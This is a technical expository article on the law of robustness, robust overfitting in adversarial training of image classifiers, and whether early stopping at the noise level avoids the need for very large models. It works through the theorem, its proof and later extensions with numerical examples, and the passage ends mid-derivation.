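# Robust overfitting, the law of robustness, and whether early stopping removes the need for very large models

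## Adversarial training, noisy labels and the claim about early stopping

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to withstand small malicious changes to its inputs. In robust overfitting, the network passes a point in this training after which it keeps getting better at withstanding such changes on its training data but gets worse at it on data it has not seen. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this problem in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and recommended stopping training early. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a theorem about how network size can limit robustness. Under certain conditions, a network that fits noisy data closely and is also smooth must have a very large number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Bubeck and Sellke suggested in passing that early stopping might also get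 around this requirement, and they cited the earlier experiments as confirmation. Whether it does depends on exactly what the theorem requires and what the experiments measured.

### Adversarial examples and how networks learn to resist them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, in whatever direction does the most harm, so that a model gets it wrong. To a person, the altered picture usually looks the same as the original. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes how such small changes can do so much damage. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.1, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative, all the shifts push the total the same way. With 784 pixels and weights of average size 0.02, the total moves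 by 784 × 0.1 × 0.02, or about 1.6. With more pixels, the total moves further, even though each pixel still shifts by only 0.1.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes whether raising each pixel's value would raise the model's loss (the penalty that training reduces), then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that this single step cut a small network's accuracy on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits from 99.2% to 6.4%.

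The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed inputs instead of clean ones. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one optimization problem inside another:

minimize over θ: Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ( f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ )

Here xᵢ is a training input and yᵢ its label, f is the model with parameters θ, ℓ is the loss, and δ is the perturbation. The attack radius ρ is the largest size the perturbation may have. In the inner maximization, the attacker finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, the trainer finds parameters for which even that worst loss is small. Experimenters measure the size of δ either as the largest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm) or as Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the ℓ2 norm).

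For a large network the inner problem is too hard to solve exactly, so trainers approximate it with an attack known as projected gradient descent, or PGD. For the ℓ∞ norm it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random perturbation within the radius ρ.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering it increases the loss.
3. Move every pixel one small step in the harmful direction.
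4. Wherever the total change to a pixel now exceeds ρ, cut it back to ρ (this is the "projection").
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

The trainer then updates the parameters with an ordinary gradient step on the perturbed images and moves on to the next batch. PGD might miss the worst perturbation, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The losses it reached were tightly bunched, with no outliers. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that gradient-based attacks will not do much better.

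The clean error of such a network is the share of unaltered test examples it gets wrong, and its robust error is the share it gets wrong when an attacker may perturb them within ρ. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a radius of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel brightness. Its clean error was 12.7% and its robust error 54.2%. Ordinary training of the same kind of network gives a clean error of 4.8%, so the adversarially trained network did worse on unaltered images and still misclassified more than half of the attacked ones. Robust error also depends on the attack used to measure it. It was 54.2% with 20 steps of PGD, 50.0% with 7 steps and 43.9% with the one-step method.

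### Smoothness, and what it guarantees

The law of robustness concerns a different quantity, the Lipschitz constant L. It is the largest ratio of change in a model's output to change in its input, or formally the smallest number for which

|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ L · ‖u − v‖

holds for every pair of inputs u and v. For a differentiable model on an ordinary domain, L equals the greatest length that the gradient reaches anywhere, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, set out in their review of the subject. A small L means a smooth model.

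Smoothness protects a prediction by limiting how far a small perturbation can move the output toward the decision boundary. Suppose a model sorts pictures into cats and dogs by the sign of a single output, positive for cat, and gives a certain cat the output 0.8. The distance from the boundary, 0.8, is the margin m. If the model's Lipschitz constant L is 4, the output changes by at most 4 times the Euclidean length of the perturbation, so the attacker needs a length of at least 0.8 / 4 = 0.2 to reach zero. No perturbation shorter than m/L can overturn the prediction. Experiments with Euclidean attacks commonly use a radius of about 0.5, and the model would need an L below 1.6 to guarantee this prediction at that radius.

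In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) used this relation to train networks whose predictions provably stay the same within some radius of each data point. When a model has one output per class and the margin is the difference between the two highest outputs, the guaranteed radius shrinks by a further factor of √2 for Euclidean perturbations.

A small L with a decent margin guarantees robustness, but a model with a large L may still be robust near real pictures, because L is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space and that slope may occur far from any real picture. L also means little without the scale of the outputs, since doubling every output doubles both L and m and leaves m/L unchanged. Bubeck and Sellke fix the scale by having the model fit labels between −1 and 1.

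The theorem uses Euclidean length, while many experiments limit the change to each pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74. A guarantee for the cat example above against any perturbation of that length would require an L below 0.46.

### Fitting noisy labels

In what follows, n is the number of training examples, d is the dimension of each input, and p is the number of parameters in the model. MNIST has n = 60,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels, so d = 784. A model interpolates the data when it fits every training label exactly. By the old rule of thumb that n equations need n unknowns, about 60,000 parameters should be enough to interpolate MNIST. Under the law of robustness, interpolating it smoothly takes around n times d parameters, or 47 million if every pixel counts as a dimension.

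The law also depends on the labels being noisy. The noise level, σ², is the average variance of the label given the input. For example, suppose the true label is +1 for a picture of a cat and −1 for a dog, and an annotator flips one label in ten at random. The recorded label for a cat is then +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, so its average is 0.8 and its variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. For a dog the average is −0.8 and the variance is the same, so σ² = 0.36.

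The value 0.36 is also the squared error of the best possible predictor. That predictor outputs 0.8 for every cat and −0.8 for every dog, because it can't tell from a picture whether the label was flipped. With 60,000 pictures, its squared error is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 on each of the 54,000 correct labels and (1 + 0.8)² = 3.24 on each of the 6,000 flipped ones, which again averages 0.36. The flipped labels account for nine tenths of the total. A model that outputs +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog has a slightly higher average error of 0.40.

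A model can still get a squared error below 0.36 on its training set by memorizing. If it outputs −1 for a particular cat whose label the annotator flipped, it reduces the squared error on that picture by 3.24 but learns something false about cats. Bubeck and Sellke say that a model fits below the noise level by ε when its training error is at most σ² − ε. Here σ² is 0.36, so a training error of 0.10 means ε = 0.26, and interpolation means ε = 0.36. Apart from small sampling fluctuations, a model can get below 0.36 only by matching some of the flipped labels.

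Real photo datasets have no such known rate of label flipping. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively equate σ² with the difficult part of the task, measured by the clean error of reasonably good models, which would be a couple of percent on MNIST. They call this part of their discussion highly speculative.

### Early stopping, and why ordinary training seldom needs it

Early stopping means ending training before the training loss has converged. In practice, people often let training run, save copies of the model (checkpoints) along the way, and afterwards choose an earlier one, usually based on its error on a validation set (examples held out of training). In adversarial training, the best checkpoint is the one with the lowest robust error on validation or test data, and the final checkpoint is the model at the end of training.

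*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) describes the usual argument for stopping early, which is that training first picks up the structure that examples share and only later fits the labels that can't be predicted from the inputs. In the example of the careless annotator, a model that starts by outputting zero everywhere has a training error of 1. The error falls as the model learns to tell cats from dogs, and by the time it approaches zero, the model has memorized the flipped labels. There should be a good moment to stop somewhere in between.

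Most people who train large networks nevertheless do not use early stopping. Rice and colleagues note that in ordinary training the test loss tends to keep improving slowly, so the last checkpoint is the best one. Large networks can even fit some wrong labels exactly and still predict well on new data, which is called benign overfitting. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) explains this with a polynomial of very high degree whose training penalizes higher powers more heavily. The curve can pass through every point, but it uses simple terms wherever they suffice and complicated ones only for what is left over. In Wilson's account, large networks are similarly biased toward simple solutions, and this bias tends to grow with their size.

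In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) studied when early stopping helps by training networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the labels wrong. Medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the training set, got worse if trained too long. In larger networks, the test error rose for a while and then fell again. Nakkiran and colleagues concluded that early stopping helps only within a fairly narrow range of model sizes.

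Noisy labels used to be considered the clear exception, and *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) still describes early stopping, or some other form of regularization, as critical for learning from them. The experiment by Boncoraglio and Zdeborová weakens that view. They trained networks on 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, plus 1,400 automobiles with random labels, and tested them on new cats and dogs. Smaller and shallower networks got worse as they memorized the automobiles. The larger and deeper convolutional networks performed best on the test after memorizing all the automobiles, and further training barely reduced their performance.

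All of these results are about clean error. Adversarial training behaves differently. An early sign came in 2014, when Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that their network's clean validation error had levelled off while its error on adversarial examples had not, and they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop training. Rice and colleagues later found across several datasets that robust test error falls to a minimum and then rises while robust training error keeps falling.

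### The claim and its two readings

Bubeck and Sellke make the suggestion about early stopping in two sentences of section 1.2 of their paper, which reviews related work. They write that "one could potentially avoid the conclusion of the law of robustness", which they spell out as the need for large models, by ending the optimization as soon as the training error has fallen to the noise level. In the next sentence they drop the "potentially" and describe the suggestion as already "empirically tested and confirmed" by Rice, Wong and Kolter.

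The two papers use different stopping rules. Bubeck and Sellke would stop when the training error falls to σ². Rice and colleagues tracked the robust error on held-out data and kept the checkpoint where it was lowest, without estimating a noise level.

"Avoiding the conclusion" can also mean two things. On the weak reading, it means that the theorem no longer applies. The law of robustness covers only models whose training error is at most σ² − ε. It gives a lower bound on such a model's Lipschitz constant L, and this bound rises with n and d and falls with p. In the example of the careless annotator, a model whose training stops at an error of 0.36 does not meet the condition, so the theorem sets no lower limit on its L, however few parameters it has. Readers can check this from the theorem's statement, without training a network.

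On the strong reading, a small network, stopped in time, can be as robust as a large one. Someone could test this by adversarially training one network with roughly n parameters and another with roughly n times d on the same images, stopping each at its best point, and comparing their robust errors on new images. For MNIST, the networks would have about 60,000 and 47 million parameters, and their robust errors should be about equal if the strong reading is right.

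## The theorem that smooth fitting below the noise level needs many parameters

The factor of d between those two networks, which have 60,000 and 47 million parameters, comes from a theorem about every function that a model with p parameters can represent. The theorem therefore applies however the model is trained.

### The statement and its assumptions

Bubeck and Sellke consider n training pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), drawn independently from one distribution, where each input has d coordinates and each label lies between −1 and 1. They take a whole class of models at once, namely all the functions f that one architecture can produce as its p parameters vary. The theorem has four assumptions:

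1. The parameter vectors lie in a region of diameter W, and moving the parameters by a distance s changes the output at any input by at most J·s.
2. The inputs satisfy isoperimetry. For some constant c, every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L, and every t ≥ 0, the probability that f(x) differs from its average by t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)). The inputs may also come from a mixture of such distributions, if the mixture has few components relative to nε².
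3. The noise level σ² is above zero.
4. The dimension d is at least a constant times cL²σ²/ε². (Bubeck and Sellke can drop this condition if they accept a bound on L that is weaker by a factor σ.)

Then, with probability at least 1 − η over the draw of the training set, every model in the class with

(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² ≤ σ² − ε

has a Lipschitz constant of at least

L ≥ ε / (σ√(Cc)) · √( nd / (p·log(1 + 60WJ/ε) + log(4/η)) ),

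where C is an absolute constant. Without the constants and logarithms, this is L ≳ (ε/σ)·√(nd/p). Solving for p gives the parameter requirement, p ≳ (ε/σ)²·nd/L².

In the example of the careless annotator, σ is 0.6 and a model that interpolates has ε = 0.36, so ε/σ is 0.6. With 60,000 MNIST images and 60,000 parameters, √(nd/p) is √784 = 28, and the simplified formula gives an L of about 17. With 47 million parameters, it gives 0.6. These values assume inputs rescaled to a length of about 1, as in the standard examples of isoperimetry. Two random inputs of that length are about 1.4 apart, so a function needs a slope of at least 1.4 to give one of them +1 and the other −1, and an L of 17 is more than ten times that minimum.

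The isoperimetry assumption means that a smooth function of many coordinates stays close to its average on most inputs. It holds for Gaussian inputs and for inputs spread evenly over a sphere or a cube. For example, if d = 784, c = 1 and L = 1, the chance that the function's output is 0.2 or more away from its average is at most 2·exp(−15.7), or about 3 in 10 million. If L = 28, the same formula gives a bound above 1, which places no restriction on the output.

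Because the theorem allows the data to be a mixture of distributions that each satisfy isoperimetry, a smooth function can still tell cats from dogs. If cats form one cluster and dogs another, the function can take the value 0.8 on one and −0.8 on the other, since isoperimetry only restricts how much it varies within each cluster. If the whole dataset came from a single such distribution, a smooth function could hardly vary over it. Bubeck and Sellke also note that isoperimetry holds on surfaces inside the input space with enough positive curvature, with the dimension of the surface in place of d. They hope that something similar is true of real images, which vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels.

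The first assumption is mild for practical networks, because W and J appear only inside a logarithm. For a network with D layers, J can grow exponentially with D, so the general bound weakens to √(nd/(Dp)). If the product of the layers' norms stays moderate, the bound barely depends on depth. A weight that a convolutional network reuses at many positions counts as one parameter.

The law does need some limit on the size of the parameters, though. Without one, a single real parameter could index a list of all smooth functions, so a one-parameter model could fit anything. Bubeck and Sellke used this idea to build a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter, which may be as large as 2^(2^d). Given up to 2^d/100 random points on the sphere with random labels, the network fits at least three quarters of the labels, and its Lipschitz constant is only of order d^(3/2). Under the law, a model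 with p = 1 would need a Lipschitz constant of about √(nd), which is exponentially larger.

Bubeck and Sellke explain that the theorem assumes noise because without it the class might contain a small, smooth model with perfect accuracy, so no lower bound on size could hold. The bound is proportional to ε, so it shrinks toward zero as the training error approaches σ² from below.

The constants in the theorem are too weak for direct use on real data. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, restated the law with every constant explicit, and the lower bound on L carries a factor of 1/512. For MNIST with a tenth of the labels flipped and 60,000 parameters, that lower bound would be less than 0.01, which any useful model exceeds anyway. The restated law also requires nε² to be above 11,000, and here it is 7,776. Peter does not claim that these constants are the best possible.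 The law establishes how the necessary L scales with n, d and p, but estimating its size for a particular dataset requires guessing the constants.

### The proof

Write each label as yᵢ = g(xᵢ) + zᵢ, where g(x) is the average label for the input x and zᵢ is the noise. Expanding the square in the training error gives

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² = (1/n) Σ zᵢ² − (2/n) Σ zᵢ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)) + (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))².

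The first term on the right is close to σ² when n is large, and the last term can't be negative. The noise is unrelated to g, so the average of zᵢ·g(xᵢ) is close to zero. The total can therefore fall to σ² − ε only if the model's outputs correlate with the noise. After allowing for sampling fluctuations, Bubeck and Sellke find that the average of zᵢ·f(xᵢ) must be at least ε/4.

In the example of the careless annotator, g is 0.8 for a cat, so the noise is 0.2 when the label is correct and −1.8 when the annotator flipped it. A model that outputs 0.8 for every cat has an average correlation with the noise of 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8) = 0. A model that reproduces every label outputs 1 on the correct ones and −1 on the flipped ones, so its average correlation is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.36.

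Now suppose that someone picks a smooth function f before seeing the training data. By isoperimetry its outputs stay within roughly L/√d of their average. Such a function is nearly constant, and a nearly constant function can only correlate with the noise by luck. Each product of the noise with the deviation of f from its average has mean zero and a size of about L/√d, so the average over n examples has a size of about L/√(nd). Bubeck and Sellke show that the chance of this average reaching ε/8 is at most

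2·exp(−ε²nd / (10⁴cL²)).

(The constant part of f could supply the remaining ε/8 only if the noise averaged far from zero, which is very unlikely for large n.) A refinement of the argument also puts σ² in the denominator of the exponent, which gives the ratio ε/σ in the theorem.

A trained model depends on the data, so a bound for a function fixed in advance does not cover it. The proof therefore bounds the chance that any function in the class fits below the noise level. If the class had only N functions, this chance would be at most N times the chance for a single function. Leaving out constants, that is exp(log N − nd/L²), which is tiny as long as L is well below √(nd/log N).

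A network with adjustable weights can represent infinitely many functions. Bubeck and Sellke therefore lay a grid over the parameter region, fine enough that every model in the class is within ε/8 of some grid model at every input. The grid needs at most (1 + 60WJ/ε)^p points, so log N is about p, up to the logarithm in the theorem. Replacing log N with p gives the threshold √(nd/p).

Each extra parameter multiplies the number of candidate functions by some factor, and each extra noisy example divides the chance of a lucky fit by about exp(d/L²). A model therefore needs on the order of d/L² parameters for each example it fits, or about d for a smooth model.

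### Distillation does not help

The proof covers all the functions in a class at once, so the result holds no matter how a function is found. Bubeck and Sellke apply this to knowledge distillation, in which a trainer first trains a large network and then trains a small one to imitate it. If the small network has too few parameters to fit the data smoothly below the noise level, training it to imitate a large network that does so won't help.

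To cover this case they consider models in which at most s of the p parameters are nonzero, where the choice of those s may depend on the data. There are at most p^s ways to choose them, which adds s·log p to the logarithm of the number of functions. The bound becomes

L ≥ ε / (σ√(Cc)) · √( nd / (s·log(p(1 + 60WJ/ε)) + log(4/η)) ).

The law depends on the large network's size p only through log p. For a network with 47 million parameters, log p is about 18, which makes up little of the missing factor of 784. Distillation could evade the law only if the large network were exponentially large. Peter reports that Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) extended the law to sparse networks by counting both the remaining weights and the information that the pattern of deleted weights carries about the data.

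The bound also holds for a checkpoint saved early in training if its training error is already well below σ².

### A construction that nearly matches the bound

The law would be less interesting if smooth interpolation really took far more than nd parameters. Bubeck and Sellke give a simple construction that needs only n(d + 1). Random points on a high-dimensional sphere almost always lie at least a distance 1 apart, provided n is at most polynomial in d. So one can put a smooth bump around each training point, with height yᵢ at the point itself and height zero from distance 1 onward:

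f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ · b(‖x − xᵢ‖), with b(0) = 1 and b(a) = 0 for a ≥ 1.

All the other bumps are zero at each training point, so f fits every label exactly. Its Lipschitz constant does not grow with n or d. Specifying f takes the d coordinates and the label of each training point. For MNIST-sized data, that is 60,000 × 785, or about 47 million numbers.

With fewer parameters, the same idea gives a steeper function. The construction projects the inputs onto a fixed subspace of dimension p/n and builds the bumps there. The projection multiplies the distances between the points by about √(p/(nd)), so the bumps must be narrower and L rises to about √(nd/p). This works down to p of order n, up to logarithms, and matches the lower bound throughout that range.

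The construction also shows that smooth interpolation doesn't guarantee good predictions. A new random point on the sphere lies about 1.4 from every training point, where all the bumps are zero, so the function fits the training set but outputs 0 practically everywhere else.

A second limitation is that the law bounds only a function's greatest slope, L. Bubeck and Sellke note that it would fail for a typical slope, because a function can interpolate the data while its average squared slope over the input distribution is exponentially small. For two-layer networks, earlier work found no tradeoff between size and another measure of smoothness, the Barron norm. Where a function is steep matters for early stopping because experimenters measure robust error near real images, while the law by itself implies only that a small interpolating network is steep somewhere, not necessarily near those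 images.

### The original conjecture about two-layer networks

The law began as a conjecture about networks with a single hidden layer. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layers Neural Networks*, conjectured that for most datasets, any such network with k neurons that fits the data perfectly has

L ≥ constant × √(n/k).

Since k neurons have about kd parameters, this is the same as √(nd/p). A smooth fit would take about one neuron per example, or 60,000 neurons for a dataset the size of MNIST, while fitting alone takes about one neuron per d examples, or 77. Bubeck and colleagues proved the conjecture when n is about equal to d. They also proved it when n is about d^q and the activation function (the nonlinear function each neuron applies to its weighted input) is a polynomial of degree q. Finally, they proved a weaker version that replaces L with an upper bound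 computed from the norm of the weight matrix.

The later universal law covers deep networks and many kinds of input, but it doesn't settle the conjecture, which puts no limit on the size of the weights. And the three-layer counterexample shows that unlimited weights can break the law. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved that two layers are safe when the activation function consists of straight pieces. This includes the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. For a ReLU network with k neurons, inputs that are Gaussian or uniform on a sphere, and a training error of at most σ² − ε,

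L ≥ constant × ε·√( n / ((k + 1)·log(C(k + 1)nd/ε)) ).

The grid argument failed because finitely many points cannot cover an unbounded region of weights. Shmalo covers the functions instead. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces that meet at kinks, and each neuron's kink lies along one hyperplane. At a typical point on that hyperplane, no other neuron has a kink that could cancel the change in slope. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L can change by at most 2L. The function can therefore be rewritten with weights bounded in terms of L, k and d, however large the original weights were, and the grid argument works again.

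This argument fails for smooth activation functions because they have no kinks, and two neurons with huge, nearly opposite weights can add up to a function with only moderate slopes. Except for very narrow networks, the conjecture is still open for general activation functions, as is the question of whether the logarithm is needed. Shmalo built a ReLU network with 2n neurons that fits any n labels with L below 5, as long as the training inputs are close enough to perpendicular to one another. For networks with about n neurons, the lower bound is therefore tight up to the logarithm.

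### Inputs that are not isoperimetric

How far the parameter requirement applies to real data depends mostly on isoperimetry, and two papers examine what remains without it. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, allow any distribution of inputs inside a ball of radius 1. They keep the assumption of bounded parameters and prove

L ≥ constant × ε·√(n/p), up to logarithms.

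The factor d disappears because the best general isoperimetric inequality for an arbitrary distribution in the ball has no d in the exponent. This amounts to isoperimetry with a "constant" c proportional to d, and substituting such a c into √(nd/(cp)) leaves √(n/p).

Wu and colleagues conclude that p of order n may be enough for a smooth fit on general data. They prove a weaker lower bound under weaker assumptions, which does not show that any particular dataset allows a smooth fit with n parameters. For isoperimetric inputs, the original law rules out such a fit. If the inputs all lay along a line, a few parameters per example would be enough, however many pixels each image had. Real images presumably fall somewhere between these two cases.

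Their other bound drops the assumption about parameters as well and holds for every function whatsoever:

L ≥ constant × ε·n^(1/d).

If n points fill a d-dimensional ball, neighbouring points are about n^(−1/d) apart. Where two neighbours have different noisy labels, a function that fits both must have a slope that grows like n^(1/d), however many parameters it has. In high dimension this hardly matters. With n = 60,000 and d = 784, n^(1/d) is 1.01, and raising it to 10 would take 10^784 examples. If the images varied in only 10 directions, it would be 3. But as the amount of data grows in a fixed dimension, even an infinitely large model can't fit the noise smoothly.

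Peter studied inputs between these extremes. Under exponential concentration, the chance that a smooth function strays from its average by t falls like exp(−√d·t/(√c·L)), with t in the exponent instead of t². Large deviations are therefore more common than under isoperimetry. An example is an input whose coordinates are independent and follow the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the Gaussian. Let Q stand for p·log(48WJ/ε) + log(16/η), which is roughly the number of parameters times a logarithm. Peter proved that the original bound survives unchanged,

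L ≥ (ε/512)·√(nd/(cQ)),

as long as Q is at most 61n. For larger models the proof gives only

L ≥ (ε/64)·√(d/c)·n/(n + Q).

The second formula matters more for the parameter requirement, because a model with nd parameters has a Q far above 61n whenever d is large. Setting L to a constant in that formula gives p of order n√d instead of nd, up to logarithms. For data the size of MNIST, that would be 1.7 million parameters instead of 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke had already sketched a bound of the form n√d/p for inputs of this kind. Peter also constructed a case with Laplace inputs where the weaker formula is correct up to a constant factor, but with Q more than 2^28 times n. For ratios of Q to n between 61 and 2^28, which include MNIST with nd parameters and a moderate logarithm, nobody knows whether the original bound holds.

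Log-concave distributions, whose densities have a concave logarithm, are an important class with exponential concentration. They include Gaussian and Laplace distributions and uniform distributions on convex bodies. For suitably scaled log-concave inputs, Peter's bound on L loses at most a further factor of about √(log d). A proof of the KLS conjecture in convex geometry, which Bizeul and others announced in October 2026, removes that loss.

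### Other losses, and classifiers

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class, and not on squared error. Bubeck and Sellke sketched an extension to other losses for models with one output. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence losses*, proved one for models with several outputs. A Bregman divergence is a loss built from a convex function φ:

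D(y, ŷ) = φ(y) − φ(ŷ) − ⟨∇φ(ŷ), y − ŷ⟩.

Squared error and cross-entropy are both of this form. Das and colleagues chose this family because these are essentially the losses for which the best prediction is the average label given the input. That makes it possible to define the noise level as the expected loss of this best predictor, whatever class of models one is using. The expansion of the squared error in the original proof also has a counterpart for every Bregman divergence, and the remaining steps go through much as before. With K outputs, any model whose training loss is at least ε below the noise level has

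L ≥ constant × (ε/K)·√(nd/p), up to logarithms.

For the careless annotator, the noise level in cross-entropy is −0.9·log 0.9 − 0.1·log 0.1, or about 0.33. A trainer who wanted to stop at the noise level would stop when the loss reached 0.33 with cross-entropy, or 0.36 with squared error. The result for cross-entropy requires every label to have some minimum probability at every input. Photographs that clearly show one thing do not meet this condition.

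Changing the loss still leaves L as the measure of robustness, and L depends on the scale of a classifier's scores. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replaced L with the average distance S from an input to the nearest point that the classifier puts in a different class. They consider a finite set of N classifiers whose lowest possible error rate on new data is R*, with log N, which plays the part of p, at least as large as n. Under isoperimetry and some regularity conditions, and for large enough n, any of these classifiers with a training error rate of at most R* − ε has

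S < max{ (constant/ε)·√(cp/(nd)), √((8c/d)·log(constant/ε)) }.

When p is close to n, both terms are of order 1/√d. For d = 784, 1/√d is about 0.04, ignoring constant factors, and the inputs have length about 1. A larger average distance requires p of order nd.

The bound on S implies that the decision boundary of a small classifier must pass close to typical inputs. A bound on L is less informative in this respect, because a large L may come from a steep slope far from any real input. However, R* is the best error rate within the chosen set of classifiers, so it includes the limitations of those classifiers as well as label noise. Von Berg and colleagues proved a similar law for networks with continuous weights, using a stronger measure of robustness based on the margin between output scores.

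### Enough parameters do not guarantee a smooth model

All these results are lower bounds, so they show what a smooth fit requires but not whether training will find one. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, studied that question for two simplified kinds of two-layer network and found a different answer for each. In both, ordinary training on clean inputs fits all the labels and ends at the solution closest to its starting point. The paper measures robustness by the model's sensitivity at a test input z, defined as the length of z times the length of the model's gradient at z. Rescaling the inputs does not change the sensitivity. If the model is robust, its sensitivity stays bounded as n and d grow.

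In a random-features model, the first-layer weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights, so the number of parameters p is the number of neurons. Bombari and colleagues proved that, with noisy labels and most common activation functions, the sensitivity at a typical test input is at least of order n^(1/6), however many neurons the model has. The result requires p to be much larger than n and d, and n to be smaller than about d^(3/2).

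Like the proof of the law of robustness, this proof starts from the fact that fitting the noise forces the gradient to be large. For this model, the sensitivity is at least d/√n, up to constants. This bound doesn't depend on p, so extra width doesn't reduce it. Since d is larger than n^(2/3) under the stated condition, d/√n is larger than n^(1/6), which is a factor of 10 with a million examples. The law of robustness permits a smooth fit once p is far above nd, but training this model doesn't produce one.

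The other model is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which approximates a two-layer network by a linear function of the changes in its first-layer weights. Here p is about d times the number of neurons. Bombari and colleagues proved a bound for even activation functions, which give the same output for −u as for u. If the number of neurons is at least of order n and at most of order d, the sensitivity is at most of order √(nd/p), up to a logarithm. This matches the law, so the model becomes robust at about the smallest p the law permits.

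The activation function also affected sensitivity in their experiments. With 1,000-dimensional Gaussian inputs and up to 1,600 training examples, the sensitivity of both models levelled off as they grew when the activation was tanh, an S-shaped function, but kept falling when it was the even function u². In the NTK model, sensitivity with tanh levelled off at about ten times the value reached with u². On pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, u² again gave the less sensitive models.

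Sensitivity at a typical test input is a weaker measure than L, which covers the worst input anywhere. For random features, this strengthens the negative result, because the model is steep at ordinary inputs and not only at unusual ones. The NTK model could still be much steeper at a few unusual inputs. Bombari and colleagues did not analyse adversarial training, which looks for robust parameters directly and might find smooth solutions that ordinary training misses.

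## What the theory says about a model stopped at the noise level

The lower bound on L is proportional to ε, so it weakens if training stops earlier and disappears when the training error is at the noise level. The parameter requirement, p ≳ (ε/σ)²·nd/L², is proportional to ε², so it falls faster.

In the example of the careless annotator, a model trained to zero error has ε = 0.36. Stopping at an error of 0.30 cuts ε to 0.06, a sixth as large, so the required p falls by a factor of 36. For 60,000 images the size of MNIST's and L = 1, the simplified formula gives 17 million parameters for the fully trained model and 470,000 for the stopped one. If p is instead fixed at 60,000, the smallest possible L falls from 17 to 2.8. The theorem's constants would change these numbers a lot but hardly change the ratios.

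A model with a training error of 0.30 may have done some memorizing. It could output 0.8 for cats and −0.8 for dogs, except on about 1,100 of the 6,000 pictures with flipped labels, where it reproduces the wrong label exactly. Or it could move every output about 9% of the way from the best prediction to the recorded label. It would then output 0.64 for a cat with a flipped label, so it would still classify every training picture correctly.

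The theorem doesn't apply close to the noise level, because it requires nε² to be large. Peter's version, which has explicit constants, requires nε² to be at least about 23,600 for a bound that holds with 95% probability. That means at least about 182,000 examples for a model that interpolates and 6.6 million for one stopped at a training error of 0.30. Better proofs may lower these numbers, but some limit will remain because the noise in a finite training set fluctuates. With 60,000 pictures, the training error of the best possible predictor typically differs from 0.36 by about 0.004, so a trainer can't locate the noise level more precisely than that.

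### Why a missing lower bound does not supply a small robust model

All this supports the weak reading of Bubeck and Sellke's claim, in which the theorem no longer applies to a stopped model. The strong reading also requires a small model that is robust and predicts well, and the absence of a lower bound does not show that one exists. A model can have a training error of exactly 0.36 and still be arbitrarily steep, for instance if it gives the best prediction on all the training pictures but changes sharply between them.

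The target function g, which gives the average label for each input, determines whether a small smooth model can have a training error near σ². Suppose first that every picture, regardless of its content, gets the label +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise. Then g is 0.8 everywhere, and a model with a single parameter can represent it with L = 0 and a training error of about 0.36. No attacker can change this model's predictions. Fitting the remaining noise with L = 1 would take about 17 million parameters, so for this target early stopping removes the whole requirement and the strong reading is correct.

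Suppose that the pictures form 10,000 tight clusters scattered over a sphere, and that a coin toss decided the true label of each cluster. The annotator again flips a tenth of the labels. Then g is effectively noise relative to any class of models chosen before the coin tosses, so the counting argument behind the law applies with clusters in place of examples. Stopping at the noise level removes the need for extra parameters to fit the flipped labels, but a smooth model still needs on the order of 10,000 × 784, or 7.8 million, parameters to represent g.

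For a target like this, a small model may have to memorize noise just to bring its training error down to σ². Let a² be the average squared distance between the model's outputs and g on the training inputs. Apart from sampling fluctuations, the expansion of the training error used in the law's proof gives

2 · (average of zᵢ·f(xᵢ)) = ε + a²,

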